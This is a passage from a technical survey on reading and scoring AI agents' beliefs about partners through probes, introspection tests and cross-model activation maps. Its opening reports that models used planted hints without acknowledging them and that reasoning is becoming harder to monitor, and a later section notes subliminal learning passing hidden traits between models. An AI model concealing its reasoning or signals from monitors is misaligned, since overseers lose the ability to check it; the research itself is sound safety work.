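A partner's written reasoning can also leave things out. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before release.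 Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that allow monitors to catch bad behaviour are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. Written reasoning is therefore becoming a less complete record of a partner's state in the models that researchers would most like to study.

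Tools that translate activations into text are a possible substitute for probes, and they don't need a new set of labelled examples for every variable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, although Lindsey's update describes them as not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested how much activation-reading tools add to an ordinary transcript. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 many such transcripts and asked it whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Access to the tools did not improve its predictions. The tools usually described both the feature of the prompt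 and the behaviour, but one tool linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a secret or a quirk into a model. So they may be more useful for finding out what a partner has in mind than for explaining why it acts as it does, but the experiment did not measure how accurately they describe beliefs.

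### Asking about a state that may not have existed

The easiest way to get a reference value is to ask the partner afterwards, but Shkolnikov objects that the model may form its answer in response to the question. Shkolnikov showed the same two models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When then asked what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread over the ten options. Every run had the same transcript until that question, and so the same internal state, which could not have contained a different choice in each run. The differences must therefore have arisen when the models answered. Shkolnikov uses the term *deferred commitment* for the practice of taking such an answer as evidence of an earlier choice.

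Suppose the partner is told to pick a drawer secretly and say "done". The observer predicts the right drawer, and the partner later says it picked the right drawer. The prediction counts as correct, even though the partner had not chosen a drawer before it answered. A probe on the partner's earlier activations would not help, because they were the same in runs that ended in "left" and runs that ended in "right".

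Repeated questioning can make a model seem to change its mind in the same way. Luo and colleagues had earlier found that a model's answers about its secret drifted during a guessing game, and they interpreted this as a change of belief. The answers of Shkolnikov's models also drifted when the models had no established choice, but the drift almost disappeared once the prompt stated their secret.

When Shkolnikov let a model select an option and kept that selection in its context, the model's later answers followed the selection in about 99% of cases. In a two-agent experiment, the partner could therefore write its choice in a private note before anyone reads the observer's activations. The choice would then exist at the time of the comparison, and researchers would know what it was.

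The objection is strongest for arbitrary choices like these. It is weaker for a belief about the key, which usually follows from what the partner has seen. A partner that saw the key move is in a different internal state from one that didn't, even before anyone asks where the key is. But the partner may not have formed the belief yet. In the stories that Prakash and colleagues studied, Llama-3-70B worked out a character's belief only when a question required it.

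### Whether models can report their own states

When the partner has a state to report, the report is useful only if it depends on that state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing a model's activations and checking whether its reports changed accordingly. To get a vector for a concept such as dust, he recorded the activations produced by the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added the vector to Claude Opus 4.1's activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

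At the best layer and strength, the model noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It had to notice the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The vectors did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards agreement. The success rate was still 18% when the prompt let the model discuss any concept if it had detected nothing, so it did not seem to be claiming a detection just to have an excuse to talk about the injected concept.

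Lindsey stresses that the model still usually failed. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injection.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that these reports depend on the injection but doubt that the model recognises it as a change to its internal state. Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so a model could succeed just by noticing that something was odd. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on normal and injected trials, but often classified the new trials as injections too. When the researchers added "manipulated prompt" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference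 apart. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models. They conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but do not claim that models lack it.

Mechanistic studies partly answer doubts about model introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed hidden states while keeping the visible text fixed, and argues that the model processes information about its state before answering, instead of translating the state directly into words. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that the components that detect anomalies also report signals that arise naturally in the model, which suggests that the ability is not confined to artificial injections. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites a follow-up in which the effect persisted when researchers removed the injected vector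 before asking for the report.

How often a partner's self-report is right matters more for choosing a reference value than whether it counts as introspection. A partner that noticed one in five large disturbances to its activations could easily misreport a difference as small as that between 0.8 and 0.6. Noticing a foreign concept is also a different task from reporting a belief about where a key is.

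### The partner as its own observer

Other studies test whether a model has *privileged access*, meaning it can report more about itself than an outsider could infer from the same evidence. This matters here because the observer is such an outsider. If the partner has no privileged access, its self-report is also an inference, and scoring the observer against it only measures whether the two inferences agree.

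The main positive result comes from Binder and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. Singh and colleagues reply that the model might simply simulate the hypothetical situation and report the result. This would still give it an advantage over an outsider, which may be enough for finding a reference value.

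Other tests found no advantage:

| Study | What the model had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Song, Lederman and colleagues | Whether its sampling temperature was high or low | No better than other models judging the same text |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit to the prompt would change its behaviour | No better than another model trained on the same data |
| Singh and colleagues | How strongly it held a factual belief against a false statement in the prompt | No better than a classifier that saw only the names involved |

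Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) had four GPT and Gemini models write sentences at different temperatures and then judge whether the temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real value. This is weak evidence about beliefs, because temperature acts on the output scores after the network has computed them, so the network has little information about the temperature beyond the text it has already produced.

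Karvonen and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss because it concerns what drives the model's behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on data about itself and about the other, and in both cases the other model predicted as accurately as the model itself. Both models are small, however, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that Binder's positive result came from larger, fine-tuned ones.

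Singh and colleagues examined the beliefs most similar to those at issue here. They re-examined a study in which a prompt contradicted something the model had learned, for instance by giving Rome as the capital of France. The model had to predict how strong its original belief was, choosing from three levels. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time, while a simple classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time. The model's answers therefore don't show that it had access to its belief, though it may have had some.

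*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Researchers who want to use a partner's reports therefore need evidence that this partner can report the kind of state they are studying.

The washing-machine experiment suggests how to get such evidence. Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models that made equally good choices, but only one model in each pair reported its preferences accurately. They scored how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but it relied most on layer 49 in the others, so the inaccurate reports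 were probably based on something other than the preferences behind the choices.

Researchers could run a similar check on a partner before using its reports as the reference value, and they would not need to know in advance whether those reports are true. The preferences in this experiment were stable and stored in the model's weights. It is not yet known whether the check also works for beliefs that last one episode and exist only in the activations, such as a belief about which drawer holds a key.

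## Putting two models' states into the same terms

When researchers record the internal states of the observer and its partner at the same moment, they get two lists of several thousand numbers each. Subtracting one list from the other would give a meaningless result.

### Why subtraction fails

The lists may differ in length, because larger models usually have longer activation vectors. They may also differ in scale. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker studied, a typical activation vector had a magnitude of about 10 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B.

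Even two models of the same size would use different axes, and Murphy and Brostow (2026) show why in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. If the activations at one layer are multiplied by any invertible matrix, and the inverse matrix is built into the layers that follow, every activation changes but the network's output stays the same. No set of coordinates is therefore better than another for producing that output. Most current models rescale their activations before each layer uses them, which limits the possible matrices to rotations and changes of overall scale, but a rotation is still enough to make subtracting one model's activations from the other's meaningless.

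Suppose model A stores the probability *p* that the key is in the right drawer and the tone *t* of the conversation as (*p*, *t*), while model B stores them as (2*p* + *t*, 0.5*t*). When *p* is 0.8 and *t* is 0.4, A's state is (0.8, 0.4) and B's is (2.0, 0.2). Subtracting A's state from B's gives (1.2, −0.2), even though both states encode the same values of *p* and *t*.

Distances can mislead even within one model, because B's state can move further when the belief stays the same than when it changes. If the tone drops to −0.4 and the belief stays at 0.8, the state moves to (1.2, −0.2), a distance of 0.89. If the belief drops to 0.3 and the tone rises to 1.4, the state moves to (2.0, 0.7), a distance of only 0.5. Real activations hold far more than two quantities, so a single belief may account for very little of the distance between two states. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of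 Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) reports an extreme case. Averaging activations over all the tokens of a text made almost any two words look nearly identical, because the first token's huge activation dominated the average.

### Decoding both agents into one variable

One solution, as in the drawer case, is to give each agent its own probe and have both probes estimate the same variable, so the activations are never compared.

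With more than two options, it is better to compare the whole distributions than just the favourites. Suppose there are three drawers. The observer's model gives the partner probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, while the partner's actual values are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Both favour the first drawer, but the total variation distance between them is 0.3. If the first drawer turns out to be empty, the observer will expect the partner to try the second, and the partner will go to the third. (When a belief covers too many possibilities to list, researchers can compare samples drawn from the two beliefs.)

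The two probes also need comparable training data. A logistic probe, the usual kind for yes-or-no variables, learns an offset that reflects how common each answer was in training. Suppose the correct answer was "right drawer" in 50% of the observer's training episodes and 80% of the partner's. If the activations carried no information about the belief, the observer's probe would give 0.5 and the partner's 0.8, only because their training sets differed. Recording both agents in the same episodes avoids this.

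The main drawback is that every new model needs its own labelled episodes. The comparison also covers only the variables that researchers thought to name.

### Learning a map between the two spaces

The other solution is to learn how one model's coordinates correspond to the other's. Researchers give both models the same texts, record their activations, and fit an *affine map*, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a fixed offset:

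$$h_B(x)\approx M_{A\to B}\,h_A(x)+b_{A\to B}$$

Here *h* is a model's activation vector on text *x*. The usual method of fitting is ridge regression:

$$\min_{M,b}\;\sum_x\big\lVert h_B(x)-M\,h_A(x)-b\big\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert M\rVert_F^2$$

The first term is the squared error over the shared texts. The second is the sum of the squared entries of *M*, multiplied by a strength α that researchers choose using held-out texts. This second term keeps the entries small, because a matrix with millions of them could otherwise fit quirks of the shared texts. The texts need no labels. Sadeghi and Becker fitted the map from B back to A separately, because a matrix between spaces of different dimensions has no exact inverse.

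Once researchers have the maps, they can move a steering direction or a probe from A to B, but the two follow different rules. A steering direction δ is a displacement. If A's state moves by δ, its translation moves by *M*δ, because the offset appears before and after the move and cancels:

$$\delta_B=M_{A\to B}\,\delta_A$$

A probe turns a state into a score. To use A's probe *w* on model B, researchers translate B's state back into A's coordinates and score it there:

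$$w_A^\top\big(M_{B\to A}h_B+b_{B\to A}\big)=\big(M_{B\to A}^\top w_A\big)^\top h_B+\text{constant}$$

We therefore move the probe by multiplying it by the transpose of the reverse map, which is the map's matrix with its rows and columns swapped. The equation also shows that moving the probe to B's state is equivalent to moving B's state to the probe.

In the two-number example, the maps are

$$M_{A\to B}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_{B\to A}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

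A's probe for *p* is (1, 0), because *p* is the first number in A's state. The transpose of the reverse map turns this probe into (0.5, −1). For B's state (2.0, 0.2), the new probe gives 0.5 × 2.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, the correct belief. It also gives 0.8 for the state with the colder tone, (1.2, −0.2). The forward map would have turned A's probe into (2, 0), which gives 4.0 and 2.4 for those two states, so its result changes with the tone.

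If researchers want to raise *p* by 0.1, the displacement in A is (0.1, 0), which the forward map turns into (0.2, 0). B's state becomes (2.2, 0.2), which decodes to a belief of 0.9 and an unchanged tone of 0.4. Converting the displacement with the probe's rule instead would give (0.05, −0.1) and a state of (2.05, 0.1). The belief would rise to 0.925 rather than 0.9, and the tone would fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

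The two rules coincide when the map is a rotation, since the inverse of a rotation is its transpose. Maps between real models may be closer to rotations than the map in the example. Murphy and Brostow moved directions that promote particular words between language models from different families, then checked the side effects on thousands of other words. For instance, a direction that promotes "dog" should also promote "puppy" more than "carburetor". By this measure, a rotation did 92% as well as the best linear map.

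### How well a moved probe works

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested the method on models of different sizes from the same family. *Stitching* means joining part of one network to part of another through a learned map. They trained the maps in both directions together and penalized round trips that failed to return the original activations. On average across eight classification tasks, probes trained on Pythia-70m and moved to Pythia-160m were about as accurate as probes trained directly on Pythia-160m.

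Translating a whole state was harder. When Pythia-160m finished a computation that Pythia-70m had started, its prediction loss was 27% higher than when it ran the whole computation itself. Directions that made Gemma-2 models answer in another language transferred better for some languages than for others. A direction taken from the 9-billion-parameter model made the 2-billion-parameter model answer in German 79% of the time, compared with 81% for the smaller model's own direction. For Latvian, the rates were 0% and 50%.

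Sadeghi and Becker moved probes and steering directions between LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma, three models from different developers. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random example with the concept above one without it, where chance is 0.5. A moved probe kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe, so a probe scoring 0.96 would drop to about 0.90. These percentages slightly overstate how well the probes transferred, because the scores were close to the maximum. Measured by how far apart they put examples with and without the concept, moved probes kept 65–79%. Moved steering directions kept 44–93% of their effect, less than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons, though all 12 involve the same three models.

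The choice of rule mattered most for Gemma. Probes moved into Gemma by the forward map performed at about chance or slightly better. Gemma's steering directions had almost no useful effect when moved into the other two models by the probe's rule. With the correct rule, they had 62–81% of the effect of those models' own directions.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on encyclopedia sentences. The maps explained 48–70% of the variation on other encyclopedia sentences, but only 13–47% on the truthfulness and sentiment texts they used to test the probes. Some of the loss may therefore come from the choice of texts. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues varied this choice across 110 pairs of models in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026). With a map fitted on ordinary questions, a sentiment probe moved to the target model was 81.7% accurate, compared with 89.5% for the target's own probe.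 Adding 256 unlabelled reviews to the texts used to fit the map raised the moved probe's accuracy to 89.6%.

Another of their tools picks the correct answer to a science question. With the map from ordinary questions, it achieved 16% of the improvement that the target's own version achieved. The texts used to make that map already included 600 questions from the same source, but without the candidate answers that the tool reads. Adding questions with answers raised the figure to 88%.

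Armstrong and colleagues explain this with a coverage score:

$$c=\frac{\big\lVert\delta\,(X^\top X+\alpha I)^{-1}X^\top X\big\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert}$$

Here δ is the direction to be moved, written as a row. Each row of *X* contains the source model's activations on one shared text, minus the average over all the shared texts. The score is close to 1 if the texts vary strongly along δ and 0 if they don't vary along it at all. In the two-number example, if *p* were the same in every shared text, the regression could not learn how B stores it. For a direction that makes models refuse requests, transfers with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the target's own effect on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. Researchers can calculate the score without any labels from the target model.

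None of these studies moved a probe for a belief about another agent. If the same principle holds for such probes, the shared texts should include transcripts of agents who know different things working together. The format of the texts matters too. Chen and colleagues had weaker results when they steered chat models to follow instructions, and they suspect this was because their training texts lacked the special markers that separate turns in a chat. In a live exchange, researchers often record a model just before it replies, which is where these markers occur.

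The choice of layers is another source of error. Researchers usually pair two layers at the same relative depth. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) instead learned which layers to combine as part of the map, for 42 pairs of models. Each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers, and restricting it to one source layer made the match worse on every retrieval measure.

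A map between two models aligns what they represent when they read the same text. Even a perfect map doesn't turn a belief about the world into a belief about a partner, so if researchers move the partner's probe for the key's location into the observer, it will read where the observer thinks the key is. To read the observer's model of its partner, they need a probe trained on second-order beliefs. A map could then let them reuse that probe on other observers.

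### A good match that the receiver could not use

*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) tested whether one model could use another's translated state. Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M read a passage and a question whose answer required combining several facts. A linear map translated the smaller model's activations into the larger model's coordinates. The translated activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the larger model's own, where 1 means the same direction. The researchers then inserted the translated activations into the larger model while it answered the question.

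| What they inserted into Pythia-410M | Responses containing the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% |
| Its own activations | 8.8% |
| A small amount of the translated activations, added to its own | 9.3% |
| Translated activations in place of its own | 0.3% |
| The same, rescaled to the normal magnitude | 0.8% |
| Translated activations from the wrong question | 0.5% |

The difference between 8.8% and 9.3% is within the noise. Inserting the model's own activations did no harm, so the insertion procedure did not cause the problem. The translated vectors were about 80 times too small, but rescaling them barely helped. The remaining error was in their direction, and it was serious despite the high similarity score, possibly because much of an activation vector is common to all inputs. A translation can then score well while losing the part specific to the question.

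The lack of improvement in the third condition is weaker evidence than the collapse in the later ones. The larger model already had the full passage, and the smaller one probably had little to add. Replacing the passage with a text message from the smaller model didn't help either (8.3%). With a baseline below 10%, the test could hardly have detected a modest benefit.

Cárdenas Piepereit obtained a similar result with three pairs of models, using a small neural network as the map. In 45–50% of cases, the translated state was closer to the target model's state for the same question than to its states for 19 other questions. Inserting the translated state into the target model shifted the generated text towards the right question in only one of the three pairs. In that pair, the shift occurred in 23% of 30 trials, compared with none in the control. Even then, the model didn't usually give the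 answer. For example, a state taken from "What is the square of 9?" produced text about the area of a triangle.

These failures are only weak evidence against moving probes between models, because a probe needs the translation to preserve just one direction, while an inserted state has to preserve everything that later layers rely on. But the failures do mean that if researchers insert the partner's translated state into the observer and the observer's behaviour doesn't improve, they can't conclude that the observer had no use for the information.

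### Two copies of one model

Many multi-agent systems run the same model in every role. The copies use the same coordinates for their internal states, so a probe trained on one works on the other without a mapping between them, provided that the training episodes cover both roles. Subtracting one copy's state from the other's is also meaningful, although differences between their prompts may hide a difference in belief.

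Agreement between an observer's model of its partner and the partner's actual state is hard to interpret when the two agents are copies. Copies that have seen the same evidence tend to reach the same beliefs, so an observer that projects its own belief onto the partner will usually be right. If the two agents have seen the same things in 90 of 100 episodes, such an observer could be right in those 90 and wrong in the other 10. Its 90% accuracy would suggest a good partner model, although it has represented nothing about the partner. Researchers should therefore separately score the episodes in which the agents saw different things, and check whether the observer's partner model predicts the partner better than the observer's own belief does.

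Divergent trials don't entirely remove the influence of shared weights. The observer may still succeed by applying its own reasoning to what its partner has seen. This possibility was hard to rule out for Cao's two grid agents. Suppose the partner sees the key go into the right drawer, then reads a note saying it is in the left one. If the observer would trust the note, it can correctly predict that its copy will too. A different model might trust what it saw. Replacing the partner with such a model, while keeping the evidence the same, would test whether the observer can learn how this particular partner thinks.

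Shared weights may also affect what the agents pass to each other. Zhang and Xin point to research on *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up another's traits by training on its outputs, even after researchers remove every reference to those traits. This happens mainly when the two models have the same base model or closely matched ones. The effect comes from training, not conversation, but it is a reason not to assume that a human reader can see everything that messages between copies contain.

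### Which solution for which question

Separate probes for the same variable, one trained on each model, are usually better for checking whether an observer is right about a particular belief. A probe moved from one model to the other loses some accuracy, which could look like a mistake by the observer. Separate probes also work for agents of any architecture, as long as researchers can label the episodes.

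A map is more useful when labels are scarce or there are many models to compare. Armstrong and colleagues estimate that their moved science-question tool did about as well as one built from 25 labelled questions in the target model. A tool built in the target model from 200 labelled questions did better. A map would therefore add little to a study of one pair of agents in a simulated game, where labels are very easy to produce. To compare the same belief across twenty models, researchers could label episodes thoroughly for one model and move its probe to the rest, using a small labelled set in each to check that the probe still works.

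Maps can also help test whether two models represent a concept in the same way. Separate probes can't show this, because both can be accurate even if the models encode the concept in unrelated ways. If a probe or steering direction from one model also works in the other, that is evidence of a shared encoding.

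## Scoring a partner model for accuracy and calibration

When both probes estimate the same variable, researchers have two numbers for each episode, such as 0.3 for the observer and 0.8 for the partner. They need a score that summarises thousands of these pairs. The score is easy to compute, but a good score is harder to interpret because an observer can agree with its partner without knowing anything about it.

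### Three measures of error

*Total variation distance* adds up the differences between two distributions over all the options and halves the sum:

$$TV(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$$

Here *p* is the partner's actual belief and *q* is the observer's model of it. In the drawer case, the distance is ½(|0.8 − 0.3| + |0.2 − 0.7|) = 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

This measure gives the same result whether the observer puts a partner at 0.3 instead of 0.8 or at 0.01 instead of 0.51. The second mistake is arguably worse, because the observer has almost ruled out something that its partner thinks more likely than not. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* reflects this:

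$$D_{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

In the drawer case, the KL divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It is 1.66 nats for the observer that assigns 0.01 where the partner assigns 0.51. The partner's distribution usually goes first because it is the reference. Putting the observer's first changes the result, to 0.58 nats in the drawer case.

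KL divergence becomes infinite if the observer gives zero probability to something the partner gives a positive probability, and probes often return values very close to 0 or 1. A few episodes can therefore dominate the average, so it is sensible to limit the probe's output to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99 and to report total variation as well.

The *Brier score* compares probabilities with facts that are either true or false:

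$$BS=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

Here *f* is the probability given to a statement, and *o* is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

The observer's 0.3 doesn't fit this formula because it is an estimate of how strongly the partner holds a belief, and the observer could be more or less sure of that estimate. The Brier score requires the observer's probability for a statement that is either true or false, such as "my partner thinks the right drawer is more likely". Suppose that probability is 0.2. The partner's actual value is 0.8, so the statement is true and the observer scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 it would score with a probability of 0.5.

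If a statement is true in a share *p* of cases, an observer that always gives it probability *f* has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². This score is lowest when *f* equals *p*, so the observer can't improve it by exaggerating or hedging.

### Drawing a calibration curve

An observer is well calibrated if the statements it gives a probability of 0.9 turn out to be true 90% of the time. To check this for second-order beliefs, researchers decode the observer's probability that the partner favours the right drawer, over many episodes. They group the episodes by that probability, then use the partner's probe to count how often the partner really did favour the right drawer. Suppose 1,000 episodes give these results:

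| Observer's probability that the partner favours the right drawer | Episodes | How often the partner did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 400 | 75% |

The calibration curve plots the last column against the first. A perfectly calibrated observer's curve would lie on the diagonal. This observer is overconfident at both ends. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) averages the gaps between the curve and the diagonal, weighted by the number of episodes in each group. Here it is 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12.

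An observer that answered 0.5 in every episode would have an ECE of zero, because the partner favoured the right drawer exactly half the time. But its Brier score would be 0.25, which is worse than the overconfident observer's score of about 0.22. Good calibration alone is therefore not evidence of knowledge, and researchers should compare any calibration result with that of a constant guess.

Probes make the calibration curve harder to interpret. If the partner's probe is right 90% of the time, an observer that is always certain and always correct will appear wrong in 10% of episodes. If the probe's error rate is the same in both directions, the true share is (observed − 0.1) / 0.8. This correction changes the 75% in the table to 81% and the 25% to 19%, so almost half of the apparent overconfidence could come from errors in the partner's probe.

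The output of the observer's probe mixes the observer's confidence with the probe's own uncertainty about the activations. The training labels usually describe the partner's actual belief, so the probe may look well calibrated on similar episodes even when the observer is not. One alternative is to ask the observer a yes-or-no question and read the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" as its next token. This needs no trained probe, but it measures how the observer would answer a question, which may differ from what it represents when it acts.

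### Correcting for probe error

Suppose each probe reads a two-valued belief correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent. If the observer's partner model is perfect, the readings will agree when both probes are right or both are wrong, which is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If the observer is wrong about its partner, the readings will still agree 18% of the time, because one probe happens to err. The observed agreement is therefore 0.82 times the true agreement plus 0.18 times the true disagreement, which gives

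$$\text{true agreement}=\frac{\text{observed}-0.18}{0.64}$$

An observed agreement of 70% thus corresponds to a true agreement of 81%. For probes with accuracies *a* and *b*, the general version is

$$A=\frac{O-(1-s)}{2s-1},\qquad s=ab+(1-a)(1-b)$$

where *O* is the observed agreement and *s* is the agreement that a perfect partner model would show.

The correction also magnifies chance variation. With 200 independent episodes, an observed agreement of 70% has a margin of error of about 6 points, which grows to 10 points after the correction. If the two probes are only 75% accurate, a perfect partner model would show 62.5% agreement, and the correction would multiply any error in that figure by four. Improving the probes is usually better than relying on the correction.

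Researchers also need to know how accurate the observer's probe is. They could test it on episodes in which someone tells the observer outright what its partner believes, though the probe may do better on these easy cases than in a live exchange. The probe's score on the test set doesn't measure its accuracy, because the labels describe the partner, not the observer.

The weakest assumption is that the two probes' errors are independent. A long, confusing conversation can make both agents' activations harder to read. Both probes may also have learned the same shortcut from their training data, such as picking the drawer that the text mentions last. If the agents are copies and share one probe, it is likely to make the same mistakes on both.

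Suppose each probe is still 90% accurate overall, but both are wrong together in 5% of episodes instead of 1%. A perfect partner model then shows 90% agreement, which the formula converts to 112.5%. That value is impossible, so the error is easy to notice. But if the true agreement is 80%, the observed agreement is 74% and the formula gives 87.5%, which is wrong but plausible. To avoid this, researchers can measure how often the two probes agree in episodes where both agents are known to hold the same belief, and use that rate for *s*.

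Verbal reports contain reading errors as well. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) studies language models playing Mafia, a game in which a hidden minority tries to eliminate the other players. After each public message, the software questions every surviving player on a copy of its conversation, so the questions and answers never enter the game. The researchers repeated a question about the top suspect five times at each of nine saved moments, and 42 of the 90 pairs of answers disagreed. All the disagreements came from the introductions and the night phase, with none among the 30 pairs from discussions and votes, so the error rate may need separate estimates for different stages of an interaction.

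### How agreement can mislead

Even with perfect probes, an observer's predictions can often match its partner's beliefs by chance. Suppose the observer predicts that the partner believes "left" in 85% of episodes, and the partner independently believes "left" in 85%. They will agree in 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of episodes, so an observed agreement of 82% is only 7.5 percentage points above chance.

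Shuffling the pairs shows how much agreement to expect by chance. Researchers compare the observer's reading from one episode with the partner's reading from another, and repeat this many times. They can rescale the observed agreement, *O*, as Cohen's kappa, (*O* − *E*) / (1 − *E*), where *E* is the agreement in the shuffled pairs. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In this example it is 0.29.

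Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, used a shuffle to test whether a model's beliefs were linked to its moves in a chess variant. Each side can secretly transfer royal status from its king to another piece, and a player wins by capturing the enemy piece that holds it. On every turn, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose a move and listed the enemy pieces most likely to be royal, with probabilities. It made 91 captures on turns when it had listed at least two pieces. The captured piece was on the list in 26.4% of these cases, compared with 29.2% in shuffled data, so there was no sign of a link between belief and action.

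Shuffling episodes doesn't control for agreement that comes from a shared transcript. If both agents read the sentence "the key is on the left", their beliefs will match within that episode but not when the episodes are shuffled, so they can pass the test even if neither represents the other. A better baseline is a third model that reads the public messages but doesn't take part. The observer has shown further knowledge of its partner only if it predicts the partner better than the third model does. Researchers can also keep the public messages the same, give the partner different private information, and check whether the observer responds to any evidence of that information it has access to.

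Projection also inflates agreement, but it isn't always a mistake. If partners usually think as the observer does, the observer's own belief is reasonable evidence about theirs. Only trials where the two beliefs differ show whether the observer can set its own belief aside when it has reason to.

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) creates such trials in a word-guessing game. It adapts an experiment in which children find pencils in a sweet box, then say what they or another child believed was inside before it was opened. Secret keywords replace the pencils. The benchmark keeps only the turns on which the model guessed wrongly before learning the keywords, so knowing them isn't enough to answer correctly about a player who hasn't seen them.

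### Separating insight from bias

In 1955, the psychologist Lee Cronbach showed that a single accuracy score for judgements of other people mixes several different abilities. Suppose an observer has two partners and estimates what each believes about a key and a note:

| Statement | Partner A's probability | Partner B's probability | Observer's model of either partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key is in the right drawer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
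| The note is in the safe | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The observer gives the same answers for both partners, yet its average squared error is only 0.04. It knows what the average partner thinks about each statement and nothing about how the partners differ. Cronbach's method separates the two. If *e* is the observer's value minus the actual value for partner *i* and statement *j*, the average squared error splits into four parts:

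$$\overline{e_{ij}^2}=\bar e^{\,2}+\overline{(\bar e_i-\bar e)^2}+\overline{(\bar e_j-\bar e)^2}+\overline{(e_{ij}-\bar e_i-\bar e_j+\bar e)^2}$$

In order, the parts measure errors about the overall level of belief, which partners generally give higher probabilities, which statements partners generally find more likely, and what particular partners think of particular statements. The last part, which Cronbach called *differential accuracy*, comes closest to measuring how well the agent knows an individual partner. In the example, the whole error of 0.04 is in this last part.

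Cronbach's method doesn't identify projection. For that, psychologists use the *truth and bias model* of West and Kenny, which predicts each judgement from the partner's actual state and the observer's own:

$$O-\bar P=b_0+b_1(P-\bar P)+b_2(S-\bar P)+\varepsilon$$

Here *O* is the observer's model of the partner, *P* is the partner's actual value, *S* is the observer's own belief, and *P̄* is the partner's average over all episodes. The intercept *b*₀ measures whether the observer tends to guess too high or too low. The coefficient *b*₁ measures how well its guesses follow changes in the partner, and *b*₂ measures projection.

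Suppose the partner's average is 0.6 and the fitted values are −0.05, 0.25 and 0.6. If the partner is at 0.8 and the observer's own belief is 0.1, the model predicts a guess of 0.6 − 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.6) = 0.3, which matches the observer's figure in the drawer case. The observer's own belief lowers the guess by 0.3, while its sensitivity to the partner raises it by only 0.05.

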